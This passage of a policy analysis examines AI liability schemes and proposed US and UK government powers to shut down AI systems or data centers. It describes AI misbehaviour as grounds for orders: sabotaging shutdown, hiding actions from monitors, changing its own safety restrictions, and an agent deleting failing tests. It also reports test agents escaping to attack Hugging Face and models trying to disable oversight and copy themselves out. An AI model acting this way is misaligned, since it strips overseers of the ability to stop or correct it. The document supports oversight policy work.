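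A general compensation fund avoids much of that difficulty by charging a whole industry. In the United States, a tax of 75 cents per dose on most routine childhood vaccines, and more on combined ones, pays for a program that compensates people with vaccine injuries. The directive also lets EU countries set up funds, preferably without public money, for victims who have nobody solvent to sue. The strongest objection is that a flat charge gives companies no reason to be careful, because a reckless company pays the same as a cautious one. A fund can reduce this problem by paying victims first and then suing any company whose fault it can prove, though proving fault would require the same missing records.

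Compulsory insurance can preserve more of the incentive, since an insurer can charge riskier companies more or refuse to cover them. It also helps victims when a company goes bankrupt. If the first company in the earlier example had carried $60 million of cover, the victims could have received the full $100 million under either rule.

But insurance works best when losses are independent, and the CrowdStrike outage showed how closely they can be linked. An insurer with 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of losing $10 million in a year, expects ten claims a year, or $100 million. If the losses are independent, it will face more than 20 claims in fewer than one year in 500. If all the losses come from the failure of one shared supplier, it will pay nothing in most years and $10 billion about once in a century. The average is the same, but few insurers could survive the bad year. They would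 probably respond by setting low limits and excluding exactly the failures that worry regulators.

The Singapore group left insurance for further study and considered a version of strict liability instead. The law would name a group of companies, such as the model's developer, the builder of the agent and the business using it. One of them would pay the victim first and then recover contributions from the others. The victim would not have to wait for the technical dispute to be resolved, which could still take years.

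Some members objected that open-ended liability could keep companies out of the market, because harm from agents can spread widely. Others warned that users would become careless, and that companies with good safeguards would pay as much as those without. The group included staff of OpenAI, Google and Meta, which could have to pay under such a rule, but the objections are still serious. The group's possible compromises included capping the amount and restricting strict liability to high-risk uses or consumer products.

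The objection about good safeguards applies mainly to the first payment. When the companies later divide the cost, a court with adequate records can charge the careless ones more, which gives every company a reason to keep its own logs. The group did not settle who should pay first. The builder of the agent is usually the easiest for a victim to identify, but it may be a small firm, in which case the victim is protected only if the firm is insured or a larger company backs it.

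## US and UK proposals for a government power to shut down AI systems

Insurance and strict liability determine who pays for a failure, but they cannot stop an AI system that is still doing harm. In the summer of 2026, lawmakers in the United States and the United Kingdom proposed letting a senior member of the government order the shutdown of such a system. The US bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would apply only after an incident. The UK proposal, an amendment, would let a minister shut down a whole data center to prevent a catastrophe.

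Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the US bill as H.R. 9917 on July 23. The text of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on Lieu's website is a draft from July 13, so details may have changed before they introduced it.

### Which companies the US bill covers

The draft applies to AI systems built with more than $100 million of computing power at current US cloud prices. It places duties on a company that runs such a system, offers it to others over the internet, and earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. A company that builds a product on someone else's model can also qualify. Personal, academic and non-commercial services are exempt.

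Because the first threshold depends on market prices, which models it covers can change as prices change. Suppose training a model takes 40 million hours on rented chips. At $3 an hour, the computing is worth $120 million, and the draft covers the model. If the price falls to $2, the same computing is worth $80 million, and the draft may not cover an equally capable model.

The revenue threshold exempts small firms, although revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. A start-up that releases its first powerful model in March 2027 would have no duties until January 2028, because it earned nothing from the technology in 2026. The Secretary of Homeland Security could close both gaps, since the draft requires the department to revise the definitions within 90 days and then every year.

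Companies above the thresholds would have to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down completely. The Secretary must also consider requiring milder measures for when there is evidence of a credible risk. These include slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities, and moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. Controls like these might have let Anthropic disable one ability of Fable 5 in June instead of withdrawing the model from everyone.

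The draft does not require companies to rehearse a shutdown. It also excuses a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, this provision might spare a company any penalty for an off switch that failed during an emergency, as long as it repaired the switch within those 30 days.

### From an incident to an order

The Secretary could order a company to act only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The draft lists four kinds:

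- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- the system's concealment of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions.

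The $100 million figure is a tenth of the one in California's SB 53, and the other three kinds require no harm. Loss of control is especially broad. If a programmer asks an AI agent to repair software and it deletes the tests that the software keeps failing, it has arguably pursued a goal nobody intended. An order has to be proportionate, which should rule out a national shutdown in that case, but the Secretary would have wide discretion to decide what counts.

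A company must report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. Before issuing an order, the Secretary has to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order then runs as follows:

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| As soon as practicable | The company preserves the model's weights and activity records, notifies users, and confirms that it has obeyed |
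| 48 hours after the order | Last chance to ask the Secretary to reconsider, though the order stays in force |
| 5 days after that request | The Secretary replies, and silence counts as a refusal |
| 60 days after the order | Last chance to ask the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, to review the order |

A company can switch a model off without deleting its weights. Keeping them lets experts examine the model later, which protects the company as well as investigators.

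Counting silence as a refusal stops officials from stalling, but it also lets them refuse without giving a reason. A company that took the full 48 hours to object could be offline for a week without learning why. The draft does not require the company to wait for the Secretary before going to court, but it sets no deadline for the judges and no expiry date for the order.

A company that defied an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations. A company that barely meets the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its models, so a $20 million daily penalty would be ruinous. One that earns $50 billion a year makes about $137 million a day and could afford to delay complying. The penalty also can't be imposed until after notice and a hearing. Against a very large company, the provision that lets the Attorney General seek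 a court order is probably more useful.

### Testing the bill on the incidents its sponsors cite

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), the sponsors' announcement, says the bill addresses the problems behind the recent attack on Hugging Face and the recent export-control order against Anthropic. The July 13 draft probably would not have allowed an order in either case.

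The Hugging Face attack came out of an OpenAI security test, and the draft excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. The draft's definition requires a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the test stopped counting as red-teaming when the agents escaped. OpenAI could answer that the agents were still working on the test's tasks, and that the draft doesn't define "other structured testing". If the government won that argument, the attack would fit the loss-of-control category fairly well.

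A second difficulty is that the draft covers companies that make "such technology" available to others, and OpenAI had not released the models involved. OpenAI qualifies if the phrase means powerful AI in general, but not if it means the particular system that went wrong.

The poor fit is partly due to timing, since most of the bill was written before OpenAI disclosed the attack. The draft is time-stamped 1:07 p.m. on July 13, about three hours after the last recorded action in the attack and eight days before the disclosure. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) linked the bill's release to the disclosure.

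The Fable 5 case fits the draft even less well, because the draft requires that something has already happened, and the government was worried about what might happen next. Anthropic knew of no harm from the bypass that Amazon reported, and the model had not resisted a shutdown or pursued a goal of its own. People had gotten it to do something its developer wanted it to refuse.

The announcement describes a wider power, over any system that "can cause catastrophic harm". Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, likewise praised the bill for letting the government act on a credible risk. In the draft, however, a credible risk matters only to the abilities that companies must build. Congress could let the Secretary issue a short-term order on evidence of a credible risk, perhaps limited to the milder measures, and reserve full shutdowns for incidents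 that have occurred.

The announcement also cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. These voters supported making companies install this capability, but the result does not show whether they would trust the government to use it.

### Alex Sobel's amendment

The British proposal was an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services such as energy, water and health care, and extends them to data centers. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, said in a debate on June 2 that "there is no big red button to shut down a data centre", according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026). ControlAI, the campaign group that published *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, worked with Sobel on the text, and 11 other members from several parties sponsored the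 amendment.

Sobel's claim is slightly too strong. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can already make emergency regulations. These can last up to 30 days but lapse sooner unless both Houses of Parliament approve them. However, ministers would have to draft the regulations during the emergency, and data center operators would have had no practice complying with them.

UK Parliament's *Alex Sobel's amendment* (2026) would allow regulations giving the Secretary of State, the cabinet minister responsible, a "last-resort" power to shut down data centers or the AI systems they run. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

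- something has compromised the security or operation of a computer system that the bill protects;
- an AI system caused the compromise or contributed to it;
- the compromise carries a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

The UK minister could act before a catastrophe began, for example if an AI agent had broken into a power grid's control system but had not yet cut off anyone's power. Under the US draft, the Secretary would first have to classify the break-in as one of the four kinds of incident.

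The amendment also covers two parts of the time to stop that the US draft mostly leaves to companies: delivering the order and carrying it out. Data centers would need equipment to carry out an order, a secure channel for receiving one, and regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, they would have to report what happened and take steps to prevent a repeat before reopening. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in each House.

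Sobel said the power would also cover the development of superintelligent AI in British data centers, but the wording covers only AI systems that are available to a substantial number of people or to essential services. It would not cover an unreleased model that escaped from a test, as OpenAI's did.

### What Parliament did with it

The House of Commons debated the clause on June 16 together with more than 40 other proposed changes, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Members rejected all three of the other changes they voted on, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. They did not vote on Sobel's clause, and the bill went to the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber, without it.

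Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, revived the idea there with Beeban Kidron and Dido Harding. Their version, in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), closes the gap for unreleased models by also counting harm from any AI system "operating from data centres". The minister could then shut down the data center, but not the unreleased model on its own. Their version places duties on AI companies as well as data centers, and failing to meet them could lead to up to two years in prison. Clement-Jones called the power a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

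Grand Committee began on September 1, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025). It does not hold votes, and a single objection blocks a change, so the clause could not have passed at that stage against the government's wishes.

The government announced its own plans on October 12. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, promised a plan for responding when AI agents cause serious harm. Narayan also said ministers were considering how to strengthen the bill, for example by having companies report near misses, but did not mention a shutdown power.

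Ministers could defend the omission by pointing to Part 4 of the bill, which lets them give directions to regulated companies in the interests of national security and might be used to make a data center disconnect an AI system. But that power does not by itself ensure that anyone has installed the necessary controls or tested them, so the duties Sobel proposes on equipment and exercises would be useful even if ministers already had the legal authority.

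On October 19 the government proposed a narrower change to help it learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported that detailed rules and a consultation with industry would follow. Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause would let the government inspect AI companies, test their systems and make developers test their own models, with sanctions for those that refuse. Smith complained that ministers had introduced it at the last stage for substantial changes, leaving little time for scrutiny. This criticism is fair because the clause's effect depends on rules that have not yet been written.

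A House of Lords committee concluded on November 16 that the bill still fell short of the security standards the country needs (Martin, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*, 2026). The Commons considered the Lords' changes on November 24, and the Lords are due to take up the Commons' response on December 7 (Business Quarter, *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges*, 2026). The bill cannot become law until both Houses agree on its text.

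### How the two powers differ

| | US draft of July 13 | Sobel's amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A covered incident has occurred | Reasonable grounds to believe an AI-related compromise could lead to catastrophe |
| Decision-maker | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two other officials | Secretary of State |
| Target | AI systems of large companies | Data centers and widely available AI systems |
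| Speed | No deadline for the halt and no exercises | No deadline for the halt, but secure channels and regular exercises |
| Review | Request to the Secretary, then the D.C. Circuit | Report to Parliament within seven days, and the High Court in some cases |
| Compensation | No provision | The High Court may order it in some cases |

Sobel's amendment has two steps. The minister first directs a data center to shut down. If officials believe that an operator has broken its duties or is about to, they can close the premises or switch off the systems themselves. Only the second step carries a right to go to the High Court, which could cancel the measure or award compensation. Read strictly, the clause would give a claim to a data center that officials had to close by force, but not to one that obeyed the minister's direction.

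An operator that obeys the order could still ask a court to review whether the minister had acted lawfully, but English courts rarely award damages in such cases. An operator that doubts the order therefore has a financial reason to wait for officials to arrive. Extending the High Court's power to the first direction would correct this imbalance.

Compensation also affects how officials behave. A minister with uncertain evidence will be tempted to wait for more if the government has to pay for every shutdown, but a mistaken order has few consequences for the minister if the government never pays. A compromise would be to pay only when a court finds that the order had no reasonable grounds, much as Chicago's inspectors in 1908 were liable only if the food turned out to be fit to eat.

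### Misuse by governments and by hackers

A government could use a shutdown power to punish a company it dislikes. People already suspected this of the June order, which followed Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Supporters can reply that the order shows the danger of having no proper law, because officials found another statute to use. If a law defined the trigger for a shutdown, a judge could at least check the decision against it.

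The US draft's safeguards are fairly weak. The two officials the Secretary must consult serve the same president. The Secretary must report each order to Congress but has no deadline for doing so, and the draft defines loss of control so broadly that many orders would be easy to justify. The British amendment requires a quicker report and an attempt to hold a debate. These steps would expose a bad decision sooner but would not reverse it.

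Shutdown orders under the two proposals would not expire automatically, whereas an SEC trading suspension ends after ten business days. If the orders had a similar limit and could not be renewed on the same facts, officials would have to produce new evidence or let the system restart.

A switch that officials can use may also attract hackers. In the June 16 debate, the chair of Parliament's committee on national security strategy said that Norway and Denmark had found kill switches in hundreds of buses imported from China, and that these could have disabled entire public transport networks. A false shutdown order to a large data center could do similar damage. Sobel's secure channels reduce that risk, and requiring a second official to confirm each order would reduce it further but add a few minutes' delay.

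### Services that depend on the system

Stopping a widely used AI system would also stop the businesses and public services built on it. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raised this concern about the US bill. The concern applies more strongly to the British power over data centers, because one building may hold an AI system alongside hospital and bank records.

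Shutting down a whole data center is harder to justify than shutting down one AI system, because it costs more. Suppose a faulty system might do $5 billion of damage if it keeps running. Shutting down only that system would cost its users $100 million, so it is worth doing if the chance of the damage is above 2%. Shutting down the whole data center would cost $1 billion, so the chance would have to be above 20%. Early in an emergency, officials may have enough evidence to shut down the system but not the data center.

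The US draft handles this better on paper, because it requires the Secretary to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when setting the rules, and to consider mandating backups. But the Secretary could consider both without acting on either, and backups work only if somebody maintains them. If a hospital's backup is a second product built on the same model, both products will stop working when the government withdraws that model.

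Mark Beall, president of the advocacy group AI Policy Network, argued in the sponsors' announcement that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", and that developers who can stop their agents will win more customers. This is persuasive when the company controls the shutdown. If a government can also shut the system down without warning, a customer may feel less secure and will probably want a contract that promises an alternative.

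### Models run abroad or downloaded

A national shutdown power is weakest against a system that runs in another country. Smith points out that Britain has no general-purpose AI developer that competes with the American and Chinese companies. If an American company serves British users from computers in Virginia, switching off every data center in London would leave the model running. British ministers could ask the company to help or try to have internet providers block the service, but they would need cooperation from people outside their control.

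The US government is better placed because many leading developers are American, as the speed of Anthropic's shutdown in June showed. That reach worries other countries. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, cited the withdrawal of Fable 5 from foreign users as evidence that a foreign government's decision could derail British public services. She also cited an estimate that Amazon and Microsoft hold 70% to 80% of the UK's public cloud market. A British off switch would not reduce that dependence, which was the objection reported by ITPro.

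Smith fears that wider British powers would also make developers hold back their models, and cites research that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. The concern applies more to routine inspections and testing, which every company would face, than to an emergency power that ministers might use once in ten years.

An order to the developer of a downloadable model does not reach the copies that other people run. The US draft mostly covers companies that offer AI as a service. If 300 companies host the same downloadable model and only five earn enough to qualify, an order could reach those five and leave the model running at the other 295. Under the draft, the Secretary must consider how developers release their weights when revising the definitions, but a new definition cannot retrieve copies that people have already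 downloaded.

Control over data centers is more useful here because it does not depend on who built the model. A minister who knew that criminals were running a downloaded model in a particular building could have the building switched off. However, this power works only for large-scale computing. A single powerful server can run many downloadable models, draws about as much electricity as a few electric ovens, and fits in an office.

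Cutting the power also has an advantage over a software switch if the AI system interferes with a shutdown command, because software cannot run on a machine without electricity. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute noted in the sponsors' announcement that advanced models in controlled tests had tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. If a system has already copied itself elsewhere, officials would have to search for the copies, as they would with a downloaded model.

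### Whether officials could decide in time

Knight Capital's losses built up in 45 minutes, and the worst of the flash crash lasted less than four minutes. No minister could have learned of either event, consulted colleagues and issued an order before it ended, so only limits already built into the system can help with failures that fast.

AI incidents can last much longer. The Hugging Face attack lasted long enough for officials to issue an order, but none of them knew about it. The US draft's 15-day reporting deadline would not help, because the 15 days start only when the company becomes aware of the incident, as they do under SB 53.

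Reporting would be quicker in Britain, where the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require regulated organizations to send a first notice within 24 hours of becoming aware of a serious incident and a fuller report within 72 hours. Business Quarter reports that these notices would go to both the regulators and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber attacks. The duty would also cover significant breaches that have not yet disrupted a service, which may be the only stage at which an order could still prevent the damage.

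The duty to have a working off switch may matter more than the government's power to order its use, because a company's own engineers will usually see the trouble first. If they have a tested switch and permission to use it, they can act within minutes and explain their decision to the minister later. Knight's technicians had neither clear instructions nor a rehearsed procedure. Both the US draft and the British amendment would leave companies to decide which employees may act alone.

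### Proposals to act before an incident

Some lawmakers want officials to intervene earlier. Clement-Jones also proposed letting the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, set safety standards for the most capable systems and suspend those that fail to meet them. With published standards, companies would know in advance what could get a model suspended, which Anthropic did not know in June. The institute has more than 100 technical specialists and already tests new models, though Narayan described weeks of work with the laboratories and the US government to keep its pre-release access.

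Kidron's "red lines" would go further. Certain AI products would need the institute's approval before anyone could offer them in the UK, and their developers would have to show that the products could not evade a shutdown or copy themselves dangerously. That standard is very demanding because a test can reveal that a system resists being switched off but cannot prove that it never will.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a still earlier intervention in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Under his proposal, the US government could block risky training, and companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Blocking a training run harms no customers, because nobody depends on the model yet, and it happens before the weights can spread. But officials would have to act on a forecast, and a court reviewing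 the decision would have no incident to examine.
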